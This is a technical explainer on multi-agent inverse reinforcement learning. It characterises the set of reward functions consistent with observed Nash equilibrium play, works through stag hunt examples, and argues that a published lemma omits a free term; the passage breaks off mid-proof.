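# Recovering reward functions from agents who play a Nash equilibrium: the feasible reward set

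## Rewards, Markov games and Nash equilibrium

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, an observer knows how the agent behaves and the rules of the world it acts in, and looks for reward functions under which that behaviour would be optimal. Ng and Russell (2000) studied the single-agent case in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

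Many real settings have more than one agent, such as firms that could enter the same market, drivers at a junction, or a handful of large traders. The best behaviour for each agent depends on what the others do, so behaviour can be called optimal only relative to theirs. The usual substitute for optimality is Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour. The feasible reward set is the set of all reward functions that make the observed play an equilibrium, and it typically contains a great many.

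### Why recover the reward

One reason to recover a reward from behaviour, rather than just copy the behaviour, is that people find rewards hard to write down. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng gave the example of driving. Drivers constantly trade speed against safety and comfort, but find it hard to say exactly how much weight they give each. In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues made the same point about the human operators of traffic signals, who may have a criterion in mind without having made it explicit. Guessing a reward is risky because a badly specified one can produce behaviour nobody wanted. In *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Yu, Song and Ermon added that suitable rewards are especially hard to find when several agents each need one.

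The other reason to recover a reward function is that it can be reused. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, point out that a copied policy is closely tied to the environment it came from, whereas a reward function can be transferred to a new one. If a commuter always drives over a bridge and the bridge closes, a copy of the commuter's habits is useless, but a reward function that counts minutes lost and tolls paid can still be used to choose a route. Economists want payoffs for much the same purpose. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, mention auctions, pricing and security games, where an analyst might ask how play would change under different rules.

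Reusing a recovered reward function in a new environment requires an extra assumption. Watching the commuter shows that the bridge is the best route, but not whether the tunnel or the ferry is second best. Two reward functions can both rank the bridge first but rank the other two routes differently, so once the bridge closes, the best route depends on which function is used. Metelli and colleagues deal with this by assuming that every reward function that fits the old environment also fits the new one.

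### Markov games and policies

A Markov game is a set of states in which several agents act at once. It consists of

- n agents and a finite set of states;
- a finite set of actions for each agent;
- a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′;
- a reward function R_i(s, a) for each agent i;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which sets how much a reward loses in worth for each step of delay.

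A joint action a consists of one action for every agent. It can be written as (a_i, a_-i), where a_i is agent i's action and a_-i is the actions of all the other agents. The reward and the next state both depend on the joint action, so no agent determines either one alone. The observer in the inverse problem knows everything on the list except the reward functions.

A one-shot game is a Markov game with one state and γ = 0, so only the first round's payoffs count. The stag hunt is a standard example. The payoffs here come from *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lin, Adams and Beling, 2018). Two hunters each choose to go after a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters, but either can catch a hare alone. Each cell gives hunter 1's payoff and then hunter 2's.

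| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1: stag | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Hunter 1: hare | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Lin and his co-authors argue that in a stock market with very many traders, a single-agent model is reasonable for one trader, who can treat the others as a random process because their actions largely cancel out. When a few traders dominate, each has to consider the others' strategies, so a game is a more appropriate model.

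A policy π_i(a_i | s) gives the probability that agent i plays action a_i in state s. The agents randomise independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. The support of a policy in a state is the set of actions with positive probability there. A policy is pure if its support in every state is a single action, and mixed otherwise. The literature calls the observed agents experts, which means only that they play optimally or in equilibrium.

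### Values

The value V of a state is the discounted reward an agent can expect from there on, when all agents follow the joint policy π:

V_i(s; π) = expected sum of R_i(s_0, a_0) + γ R_i(s_1, a_1) + γ² R_i(s_2, a_2) + …, starting from s_0 = s.

The action value Q is the return the agent can expect if everyone plays the joint action a now and follows π afterwards.

Q_i(s, a; π) = R_i(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_i(s′; π).

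Suppose the two hunters meet every day, with γ = 0.9, and always hunt stag. Each hunter's value is then 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 2 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. If hunter 1 goes after a hare today and returns to the stag tomorrow, the action value is 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, which is 1 less than if he had hunted stag today. In the one-shot game, γ is 0, so Q is the payoff in the table and V is the expected payoff.

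### Nash equilibrium and the induced decision problem

A joint policy π is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i, every state s and every alternative policy π_i′,

V_i(s; π) ≥ V_i(s; π_i′, π_-i).

On the right-hand side, only agent i has changed its policy. In the one-shot stag hunt, two hunters who both hunt stag are in equilibrium, since either would drop from 2 to 1 by switching alone. Two hunters who both hunt hare are also in equilibrium, since either would drop from 1 to 0 by switching alone. They would both be better off if they switched together, but the definition covers only changes by a single agent. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each hunts stag half the time, because against such a partner both actions give 1 on average. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, though some games have only mixed ones.

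Fixing the other agents' policies turns the game, for one agent, into an ordinary single-agent problem. This is the induced decision problem. With two agents, where agent 1 picks a and agent 2 picks b according to π_2, agent 1 faces the averaged rewards and transitions

R̄_1(s, a) = Σ_b π_2(b | s) R_1(s, a, b) and P̄(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_2(b | s) P(s′ | s, a, b).

A Nash equilibrium is then a joint policy in which every agent behaves optimally in its own induced problem. That gives a practical test. Instead of comparing π_1 with infinitely many alternatives, it is enough to check one action at a time:

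Σ_b π_2(b | s) Q_1(s, a, b; π) ≤ V_1(s; π) for every state s and action a,

and likewise for agent 2.

Averaging over the other players' actions also makes rewards harder to recover in games than in single-agent problems. If hunter 2 hunts stag with probability 0.6, stag is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 to hunter 1, and hare is worth 1. A different hunter 1, who gets 1.2 from stag whatever hunter 2 does, would face the same averages and have the same reasons to act. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, describe the same problem for a firm deciding whether to enter a market. A profit that depends heavily on the rival's presence can look identical to one that does not depend on it.

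### The Nash gap

Policies learned from a recovered reward will often miss equilibrium in the true game by some amount, and the Nash gap measures that amount. It is the most that any agent could gain by deviating alone:

Gap(π) = the maximum, over agents i, states s and policies π_i′, of V_i(s; π_i′, π_-i) − V_i(s; π).

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this measure from work on imitation learning. Their formula leaves the starting state implicit. If we also take the maximum over starting states, the gap is zero exactly when π is a Nash equilibrium as defined above.

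If both hunters hunt stag with probability 0.6 in the one-shot game, each expects 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.12. If the other's strategy stays fixed, the best either can do is always hunt stag, which yields 1.2, so the gap is 0.08. If one hunts stag and the other hare, each could gain 1 by switching, so the gap is 1. A gap should be judged relative to the range of possible values. In the daily hunt with γ = 0.9, values run from 0 to 20, so a gap of 1 is far less serious than in the one-shot game.

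### The feasible reward set

Let G be a Markov game without its reward functions, and let π be the equilibrium the observer sees. Freihaut and Ramponi define the feasible reward set as

𝓡(G, π) = all (R_1, …, R_n) such that V_i(s; π) ≥ V_i(s; π_i′, π_-i) for every agent i, state s and policy π_i′.

The inequality is the Nash condition again, with the roles swapped: the policy is now fixed and the rewards vary. (With only one agent it reduces to the condition that π is optimal.)

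With π fixed, values are linear in the rewards, so every condition on the feasible set is a linear inequality. The average of two feasible reward functions is therefore feasible, and so is any positive multiple of one. Linearity also makes the inverse problem computationally easier than the forward one in one respect. Freihaut and Ramponi note that finding even one equilibrium from given rewards is intractable in general Markov games, whereas checking a candidate reward against a known equilibrium only requires testing a finite list of linear inequalities.

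The conditions on agent 1's rewards don't depend on agent 2's rewards, so each agent's rewards can be recovered separately. The exception is when the observer assumes some link between them, for example that one agent's gain is the other's loss.

All of this assumes that the agents are playing a Nash equilibrium, which their actions alone cannot confirm. Lin, Adams and Beling state that the observer has to know the type of play in advance. They illustrate a different type with a basketball team whose players maximise the team's total points. An observer who assumed that these players were in a Nash equilibrium, each pursuing their own reward, could attribute rewards to them that they do not have.

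### Two sources of ambiguity

Many reward functions are consistent with the same behaviour. If the reward is zero everywhere, for example, no agent can gain by deviating, so every policy is an equilibrium. The zero reward therefore belongs to every feasible reward set, and the equilibrium condition alone cannot identify the true reward function within that set. Excluding zero does not help much, because the equilibrium condition still constrains the other rewards only weakly. With one state and two agents who have ten actions each, agent 1's reward function has 100 entries, one for each joint action, but the equilibrium test gives at most ten conditions on them, one for each of agent 1's own actions.

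The second ambiguity does not arise with a single agent. A single-agent problem may have several optimal policies, but they all have the same value. In a game, one set of rewards can have several equilibria with different values. In the stag hunt, each hunter gets 2 in one pure equilibrium and 1 in the other, so even an observer who recovered the reward table exactly could not tell from it which animal the hunters will go after next time. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) identifies this as one of the two main difficulties that games bring, along with the loss of a simple notion of optimality.

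It also explains why the Nash gap has replaced the usual measure in single-agent work, the difference in value between the expert's policy and the learned one. If the experts hunt stag and the learned policies have them hunt hare, each hunter is worse off by 1, but the learned policies are still an equilibrium, so their Nash gap is zero. The two ambiguities can also compound each other, since a reward function picked from the feasible set may have equilibria that the true one lacks.

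### The work so far

Stuart Russell described the inverse problem in 1998. Two years later, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They called the existence of many such functions "degeneracy" and proposed heuristics for choosing among them. Most research over the next two decades focused on how to make that choice.

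In 2010, Natarajan and colleagues extended the problem to several agents, but a central controller coordinated the agents, so they did not compete. In 2011, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell recovered a whole region of compatible payoffs in one-shot games, but for correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal may coordinate the players. A 2014 paper by Lin, Beling and Cogill covered two-player Markov games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A 2018 paper by Lin, Adams and Beling dropped that restriction and covered five types of play. Both of these papers recovered only one reward function per agent.

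In 2021, Metelli and colleagues shifted the analysis from a single recovered reward to the whole single-agent feasible set, because results about a single reward depend on the rule that picked it. They studied how errors in the data distort the set. Freihaut and Ramponi extended this analysis to experts who play a Nash equilibrium, in a paper first posted in November 2024 and published at NeurIPS in 2025. They credit Fu and colleagues (2021) with first noticing how limited the evidence from a single equilibrium is.

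Three papers from 2026 respond to that limit. Barbara and colleagues keep the entire feasible set, for two-player one-shot games, and work out how many observations are needed to estimate it. Liu and Lin ask how much variation in rivals' behaviour and in the transition rule would be enough to identify the payoffs. *MA-UITD*, a method for inferring rewards from recorded social behaviour, searches for one representative set of rewards that makes the observed actions more likely than the alternatives, rather than for the unique true rewards.

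## One agent: the rewards that explain an optimal policy

A single agent has nobody to respond to, so the observed policy only has to be optimal. For this case Metelli and colleagues derived a formula that generates every feasible reward function and no others. A reward function R is feasible for an expert with policy π if and only if there are numbers V(s), of any sign, and A(s, a) ≥ 0 such that, for every state s and action a,

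R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − A(s, a) · 1[π(a | s) = 0].

The last factor equals 1 if the expert never plays a in s and 0 otherwise, so the A term is zero for every action the expert plays.

### Deriving the formula

The derivation starts from a test that goes back to Ng and Russell. Let V and Q be the values of the expert's own policy under R. Then R is feasible exactly when

- Q(s, a) = V(s) for every action the expert plays in s, and
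- Q(s, a) ≤ V(s) for every action it does not play.

If some action had a Q above V, the expert could gain by switching to it, so its policy would not be optimal. Conversely, if no action has a Q above V, playing a different action once and then returning to π never helps. Switching any finite number of times doesn't help either, because the last switch gains nothing and can be removed, then the one before it, and so on. Discounting makes rewards after a long delay negligible, so no policy beats π. The actions the expert plays have Q equal to V because V is the average of their Q values, and if no number in a list exceeds the list's average, they all equal it.

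Now write A(s, a) = V(s) − Q(s, a) for the shortfall of each unplayed action. Both conditions fit into one equation:

Q(s, a) = V(s) − A(s, a) · 1[π(a | s) = 0], with A ≥ 0.

By definition, Q(s, a) also equals R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′). Setting the two expressions equal and solving for R gives the formula.

So every feasible reward has this form. Conversely, the formula gives a feasible reward R for any V and any A ≥ 0. The A term is zero for every action the expert takes, so the expert's expected discounted rewards are V(s_0) − γV(s_1), then γV(s_1) − γ²V(s_2), and so on. Everything cancels except V(s_0), so V is the expert's value function under R. By the definition of Q, the value of each action is then V(s) minus a nonnegative number. No action is worth more than V(s), so the expert is optimal.

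### What the two terms mean

Researchers call the V part reward shaping. The V terms cancel for any policy, not only the expert's, so adding V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) to a reward function raises the value of every policy in state s by exactly V(s) and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Shaping changes when the agent receives reward. For example, it can give an agent extra reward early for reaching a high-reward place and subtract the same amount, adjusted for discounting, from the reward the agent receives there later.

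The A part is what the expert would lose by playing an action once and then going back to its usual policy. An observer who never sees the action can infer that this loss is not negative, but can't tell how large it is.

The transition rule affects only the shaping part, and the expert's choice of actions affects only the A part. Setting V = 0 and A = 1 gives a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) points out that this reward is available whenever the observer has seen the expert's actions. But it is of little use, because it only restates the policy and transfers no better than a copy of it.

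### A two-state example

Suppose there are two states, x and y, and γ = 0.5. In x, the agent can move to y or stay in x. In y, it can play a or b, and both keep it in y. The expert moves to y when in x and plays a in y.

Playing a forever gives V(y) = R(y, a) / (1 − 0.5) = 2R(y, a). Moving from x gives V(x) = R(x, move) + 0.5 · V(y) = R(x, move) + R(y, a). The expert must not gain from either of the actions it avoids:

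- In y, R(y, b) + 0.5 · V(y) ≤ V(y), which simplifies to R(y, b) ≤ R(y, a).
- In x, R(x, stay) + 0.5 · V(x) ≤ V(x), which simplifies to R(x, stay) ≤ 0.5 · (R(x, move) + R(y, a)).

The feasible set consists of all choices of the four numbers that satisfy these two inequalities. The following reward function satisfies both, since 1 ≤ 3 and 1 ≤ 1.5.

| State and action | Reward R | Action value Q | Loss A |
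|---|---|---|---|
| x, move (played) | 0 | 3 | none |
| x, stay | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| y, a (played) | 3 | 6 | none |
| y, b | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The formula returns the same rewards. For staying in x, for example, it gives 3 − 0.5 · 3 − 0.5 = 1. Staying has a higher immediate reward than moving, but the expert still moves because of the rewards it can get in y. If R(x, stay) rises to 2 and the other rewards don't change, the second inequality fails. An agent that stayed in x forever would then collect 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4, more than the 3 it gets from moving, so this reward function is infeasible.

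### How much the behaviour leaves open

A deterministic expert plays one action in each state and avoids |A| − 1 others, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, so its behaviour imposes |S|(|A| − 1) inequalities on |S||A| rewards. With ten states and ten actions, that is 90 inequalities on 100 rewards. In the one-state game with ten actions per player, a pure equilibrium imposes only nine inequalities on each player's 100 rewards, one for each action the player avoids. These inequalities exclude some rewards, but the remaining set still has all 100 dimensions. In the formula, the |S| values V can rise or fall freely and the |S|(|A| − 1) losses A can grow without limit, unless the observer assumes a bound on rewards.

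Every reward function has at least one deterministic optimal policy. The feasible sets of the deterministic policies therefore cover all possible rewards, and they overlap only at rewards for which actions tie. The two-state example has four deterministic policies, so watching the expert narrows the true reward to one of four regions but does not determine where in that region it lies.

An expert that randomises reveals slightly more about its reward. If it sometimes plays b in y as well, the first inequality becomes an equality, R(y, b) = R(y, a). Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) observe in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the exact probabilities add no information. An optimal agent randomises only between equally good actions, so we learn the same thing whether it plays b 1% or 99% of the time.

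Constant rewards, including the zero reward, are feasible whatever the expert does. If every reward equals c, then V(s) = c / (1 − γ) and A = 0 satisfy the formula, and every policy is optimal. More generally, any choice of V with A = 0 gives a reward that makes every policy optimal. In the example, V(x) = 4 and V(y) = 2 give rewards of 3 for moving, 2 for staying and 1 for either action in y. Moving and staying are equally good despite their different immediate rewards, because an agent that stays forever collects 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4, and one that moves collects 3 + 0.5 · 2 = 4. Requiring every A to be strictly positive rules out all these rewards and makes a deterministic expert's policy the only optimal one, but it doesn't determine the size of each A.

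All optimal policies for one reward function have the same values, because each must be at least as good as every other policy, including the other optimal ones. This argument does not apply to Nash equilibria, which only require that no agent can gain by changing its policy alone.

Even with one agent, the policies' values agree only under the reward that the policies optimise. Suppose the table above holds the true rewards, but an observer recovers the reward with V(x) = 4 and V(y) = 2. A learner trained on the recovered reward may stay in x forever, which is optimal under that reward. Under the true reward, the learner earns 2 while the expert earns 3.

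### Watching less skilled experts

Observing suboptimal experts as well as the optimal one can limit the losses A. *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a racing team that can observe test drivers and young talents as well as its professionals. The paper assumes that the observer knows a bound ξ on how much worse each extra expert is than the optimal one, in every state.

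The formula implies that, under a feasible reward, any policy's value is V(s) minus the expected discounted sum of the losses A it incurs. The extra condition is therefore that this sum is at most ξ for the weaker expert's policy. Poiani and colleagues prove that a reward fits all the experts exactly when it satisfies the original formula and this condition for each weaker expert.

Suppose a second expert in the two-state example stays in x forever, and plays a whenever it starts in y. It loses A(x, stay) at every step, for a total of A(x, stay) · (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 2A(x, stay). If the observer knows that it is at most 0.5 worse than the first expert, A(x, stay) can be at most 0.25. The reward in the table, under which the second expert earns 2 instead of 3, is no longer feasible. R(x, stay) now has a lower limit as well as an upper one:

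0.5 · (R(x, move) + R(y, a)) − 0.25 ≤ R(x, stay) ≤ 0.5 · (R(x, move) + R(y, a)).

R(y, b) has no lower limit, because the second expert never plays b either. A weaker expert helps only where it takes an action that the optimal expert does not, and only if it is nearly as good.

The weak point of the method is obtaining the bound ξ. Poiani and colleagues show how to derive one without knowing the reward, for example when the second expert pursues the same reward with a different discount factor γ′. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most 2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)). For discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, this bound is 10, which is also the largest gap that any two policies could have, so it excludes no rewards. For 0.9 and 0.89 it is about 1.8, which does exclude some.

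An upper bound on a weaker expert's mistakes also never excludes constant rewards, since no action is a mistake under them. A lower bound does exclude them, because if the observer knows that the test driver is at least slightly worse than the professional, some A must be positive. An earlier version of the paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), also covers the case where the observer knows the gap exactly. If a deterministic second expert is worse by exactly ξ in every state, each action it plays has a loss of exactly (1 − γ)ξ. One such expert for each unplayed action would determine every A and leave only V unknown. Few real experts would qualify, because if the two experts play the same action in even one state, no reward function fits and the feasible set is empty.

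### Watching in other environments

A change of environment can also limit the losses, even if the observer knows nothing about anyone's skill. Suppose moving in the two-state example now fails three times out of four, leaving the agent in x. Under the rewards in the table, staying forever is worth 2 and repeatedly trying to move has an expected value of 1.2, so the expert would stay. An observer who sees this can infer that R(x, stay) ≥ (4R(x, move) + R(y, a)) / 5. If R(x, move) is 0 and R(y, a) is 3, the expert's choice in the original environment implies that R(x, stay) is at most 1.5, and its choice in the new one implies that R(x, stay) is at least 0.6. Constant rewards are still feasible, as they are after any number of observations of optimal behaviour.

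*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) turns this idea into an algorithm that looks for one reward minimising the summed shortfalls of several experts, each acting under different transition rules. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the observer also chooses which transition rules to watch the expert under, within a limited budget. That method assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the expert sometimes plays worse actions. Such an expert's choices reveal more about the reward than those of a strictly optimal one.

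### Errors, gaps in the data and large problems

The formula assumes that the observer knows the transition rule and the expert's policy exactly. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli studied the case where the observer has only estimates of both. For problems with a fixed number of steps and bounded rewards, they proved that a small error in the transition rule changes the feasible set only slightly, provided the observer has correctly identified which actions the expert plays.

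This stability can disappear under common restrictions on the rewards, which reduce ambiguity but can make the estimated set much more sensitive to errors in the data. Suppose rewards depend only on the state, and the expert's action leads to state A rather than state B slightly more often than the alternative action does. If a small estimation error reverses this order, the expert looks optimal only if A's reward is no higher than B's. With rewards between −1 and 1, the true set then contains a reward function that differs by at least 1, in some entry, from every reward function in the estimated set, however small the error was. If rewards can also depend on the action, a tiny bonus for the expert's action is enough to make it optimal under the estimate. Requiring a minimum gap between the expert's action and the others can even leave the estimated set empty.

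Often the observer has only a fixed set of recordings, which don't cover states the expert never visits. The original definition of the feasible set requires the expert to be optimal in every state. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati and colleagues therefore require only that the expert earns as much as possible from where it starts. The new set contains the old one. For instance, if the agent in the two-state example always starts in y, the inequality for x no longer applies.

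The new set still depends on where unplayed actions would have led, which recordings may never show. If they don't, no amount of such data can determine the set. Lazzati and colleagues propose estimating two sets instead, an inner one of rewards that are certainly feasible given the data and an outer one that contains every reward that could be feasible.

In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) proved that the number of expert samples needed to estimate the feasible set grows at least in proportion to the number of states, even if the expert is deterministic and the observer can query it in any state. This holds even when rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a modest number of known features, a common assumption for large state spaces. Each state can contribute its own inequality, so a state that the observer has not sampled may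 change the set. If the observer already knows the expert's policy, the dependence on the number of states disappears.

Linear rewards can also leave too few candidate reward functions. For example, a one-step problem might have a single feature that is higher for the expert's action than for another action in one state, and lower in a second state. The first state requires a weight of at least zero and the second a weight of at most zero, so only the zero reward remains. An observer who gets this result should suspect the features, since the alternative is that the expert has no preferences.

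Lazzati and colleagues respond by replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a reward is feasible with a measure of how far the expert falls short of optimal under that reward. Feasible rewards score zero, and nearly feasible ones score close to zero. Their algorithm tests whether a candidate's score is small enough, and under the linear assumption the data it needs does not grow with the number of states. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) extends the framework to a suboptimal expert whose shortfall lies between two known limits.

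## The stag hunt: rewards that explain a pure equilibrium

In a pure equilibrium, nobody randomises, so each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem in which the other agents behave like a predictable part of the environment. The single-agent formula applies to this problem, which includes only the rewards the agent can get while everyone else follows the equilibrium. The observed play gives no information about what the agent would get if someone else deviated.

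Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate this with a stag hunt. Suppose each hunter gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare, and 0 if they choose differently. This differs from the earlier stag hunt, in which a lone hare hunter still got 1.

| | Hunter 2: stag | Hunter 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter 1: stag | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Hunter 1: hare | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has two pure equilibria, one where both hunters hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. It also has a mixed equilibrium where each hunts stag a quarter of the time, since stag and hare then both give 0.75 on average. Now suppose an observer sees both hunters hunt stag but doesn't know any of the payoffs.

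### One inequality per hunter

Hunter 1 could have gone after a hare while hunter 2 kept hunting stag. In equilibrium this cannot be an improvement, so

R_1(stag, stag) ≥ R_1(hare, stag),

where hunter 1's action comes first. In the same way, R_2(stag, stag) ≥ R_2(stag, hare). There are no other conditions. R_1(stag, hare) and R_1(hare, hare) can be any numbers at all, because both are payoffs for a situation in which hunter 2 hunts hare, and hunter 1 cannot bring that about by changing his own action.

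Barbara and colleagues get the same result for a general game with two actions per player. They write payoffs as losses, which reverses the inequality, and limit every entry to between −1 and 1. The two free entries can still take any value in that range.

Freihaut and Ramponi give two other games that satisfy both inequalities. The table lists them next to the true game, with names that describe how they differ from it.

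| Hunter 1, hunter 2 | True game | Dominance game | Mismatch game |
|---|---|---|---|
| stag, stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| hare, stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| stag, hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| hare, hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the dominance game, hunting stag is better for hunter 1 whatever hunter 2 does. It gives hunter 1 a reward of 2 instead of 0 if hunter 2 hunts stag, and 0 instead of −1 if hunter 2 hunts hare. The same is true for hunter 2, so both hunting stag is the only equilibrium. The hunters no longer have a coordination problem, because neither needs to guess what the other will do.

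In the mismatch game, hunting different animals is an equilibrium. If hunter 1 hunts stag and hunter 2 hunts hare, hunter 1 gets −1 and would get −10 by switching. Hunter 2 gets 2 and would still get 2 by switching. Neither gains by switching, and the same is true with the roles reversed. In the true game, either hunter would gain by switching to the other's animal.

Both hunters hunting stag is still an equilibrium after the change, so Freihaut and Ramponi's description of it as turning a coordination game into an anti-coordination game is a little too strong for this example. Any pair of policies is an equilibrium as long as at least one hunter hunts stag for certain, because that hunter has no reason to switch and the other is indifferent between the two animals.

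The mismatched equilibria depend on this indifference. If each hunter's payoff for hunting hare alone were 1.9 instead of 2, the lone hare hunter would gain 0.1 by joining the stag hunt. With two actions per player, the two payoffs must always be equal, because (stag, hare) can be an equilibrium only if R_2(stag, hare) ≥ R_2(stag, stag), and the observed play requires the opposite inequality. An observer who assumes that the hunters strictly prefer what they do can therefore rule out the mismatch game.

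The same assumption does not rule out the dominance game or, in general, prevent new equilibria. Whether both hunting hare is an equilibrium depends only on the free payoffs. If the dominance game were the true one, the stag hunt would be a feasible explanation of it, with an extra equilibrium at hare and no ties. Such extra equilibria can harm agents who later act on the recovered reward, as in the battle of the sexes below.

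The observer would learn more by also seeing the same hunters play their other pure equilibrium, in which both hunt hare. Hunter 1's payoffs would then have to satisfy R_1(hare, hare) ≥ R_1(stag, hare). This would rule out the dominance game, since −1 is less than 0, and the mismatch game, since −10 is less than −1. But hunters who have settled on stag may never both hunt hare.

### The formula for any pure equilibrium

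The same reasoning gives the exact feasible set for any Markov game with a pure equilibrium. Let e_i(s) be the action that agent i plays in state s, and e_-i(s) the actions that the others play there. A reward function R_i is feasible for agent i if and only if there are numbers V_i(s) and F_i(s, a) of any sign, and A_i(s, a) ≥ 0, such that for every state s and joint action a,

R_i(s, a) = V_i(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_i(s′) − A_i(s, a) · 1[only i deviates] + F_i(s, a) · 1[some other agent deviates].

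Each factor 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The condition "some other agent deviates" still holds if agent i deviates too. If nobody deviates, both factors are 0 and only the V terms remain.

The proof uses the induced decision problem. The other agents play e_-i(s) for certain, so there is nothing to average over, and the rewards and transitions that agent i faces are

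R̄_i(s, a_i) = R_i(s, a_i, e_-i(s)) and P̄(s′ | s, a_i) = P(s′ | s, a_i, e_-i(s)).

The observed policies are a Nash equilibrium exactly when each agent's policy is optimal in its own induced problem.

Suppose first that R_i is feasible. Then e_i is optimal in the induced problem, and the single-agent formula supplies numbers V_i and A_i ≥ 0 such that, for every action a_i,

R_i(s, a_i, e_-i(s)) = V_i(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a_i, e_-i(s)) V_i(s′) − A_i(s, a_i, e_-i(s)) · 1[a_i ≠ e_i(s)].

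This is the general formula for every joint action in which the others keep to the equilibrium. For all remaining joint actions, let F_i(s, a) be whatever is left over:

F_i(s, a) = R_i(s, a) − V_i(s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_i(s′).

The general formula then holds for those as well, because F_i may be any number.

For the other direction, suppose R_i comes from the formula. The induced problem contains only joint actions in which the others play e_-i(s), and for these the F term is zero. The formula then reduces to the single-agent one, so e_i is optimal in the induced problem and V_i is its value. If this holds for every agent, no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, so the observed policies are a Nash equilibrium.

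Fu, Tacchetti, Perolat and Bachrach (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also reduce the multi-agent problem to one single-agent problem per agent, to build algorithms that scale. They observe that rewards learned naively tend to lack insightful structure. The F term may be part of the reason, since none of the single-agent problems provides information about it when the equilibrium is pure.

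### What the free term means

V_i and A_i mean the same as they do for one agent. F_i equals Q_i(s, a) − V_i(s), which is the change in agent i's return if other agents deviate once, with or without agent i, and everyone then goes back to the equilibrium. Agent i's choice of policy does not depend on this change, so the observer cannot infer its size or whether it is a gain or a loss.

For hunter 1, the three games give the following numbers.

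| | True game | Dominance game | Mismatch game |
|---|---|---|---|
| V_1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A_1(hare, stag) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| F_1(stag, hare) | −3 | −2 | −3 |
| F_1(hare, hare) | −2 | −3 | −12 |

The two F values determine what hunter 1 should do if hunter 2 hunts hare. In the true game he loses less by hunting hare too (−2 against −3), so both hunting hare is an equilibrium. In the other two games he loses less by hunting stag, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both to hunt hare.

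When hunter 2 hunts hare, hunter 1's best response depends only on the difference between the two values. Adding 5 to both would make hunter 1 better off but would not change that response. In a game with several states, it could change his choices in other states, because he would gain more from reaching a state where hunter 2 hunts hare.

As long as the transition rule stays the same, changing V_i while keeping A_i and F_i fixed only adds shaping, which preserves all the game's equilibria. The observed policies stay in equilibrium for any values of F_i and any nonnegative values of A_i, but changing F_i or A_i can create or remove other equilibria.

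A joint action can limit one agent's payoff without limiting the other's. When hunter 1 hunts hare and hunter 2 hunts stag, only hunter 1 is deviating, so his payoff has an upper limit and hunter 2's is unconstrained. When both hunt hare, both payoffs are unconstrained.

### An error in the published formula

Freihaut and Ramponi also give an explicit formula for pure equilibria, as Lemma C.4 in their appendix, but it has no F term:

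R_i(s, a) = V_i(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_i(s′) − A_i(s, a) · 1[only i deviates].

The lemma states that a reward function is feasible if and only if it has this form. The "if" part is correct, since this is the general formula with F_i = 0. The "only if" part is not. In the stag hunt, the formula subtracts nothing when hunter 2 hunts hare, so it requires

R_1(stag, hare) = R_1(hare, hare) = V_1 = R_1(stag, stag) = 3.

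The true payoffs are 0 and 1, so the lemma excludes the game that the hunters are playing. It also excludes the dominance game and the mismatch game, which Example D.1 in the same appendix presents as feasible. That example and the paper's main text correctly treat R_1(stag, hare) and R_1(hare, hare) as unrestricted.

The slip is in the last step of the proof of Lemma C.3, which Lemma C.4 relies on. Lemma C.3 claims that, for a pure equilibrium,

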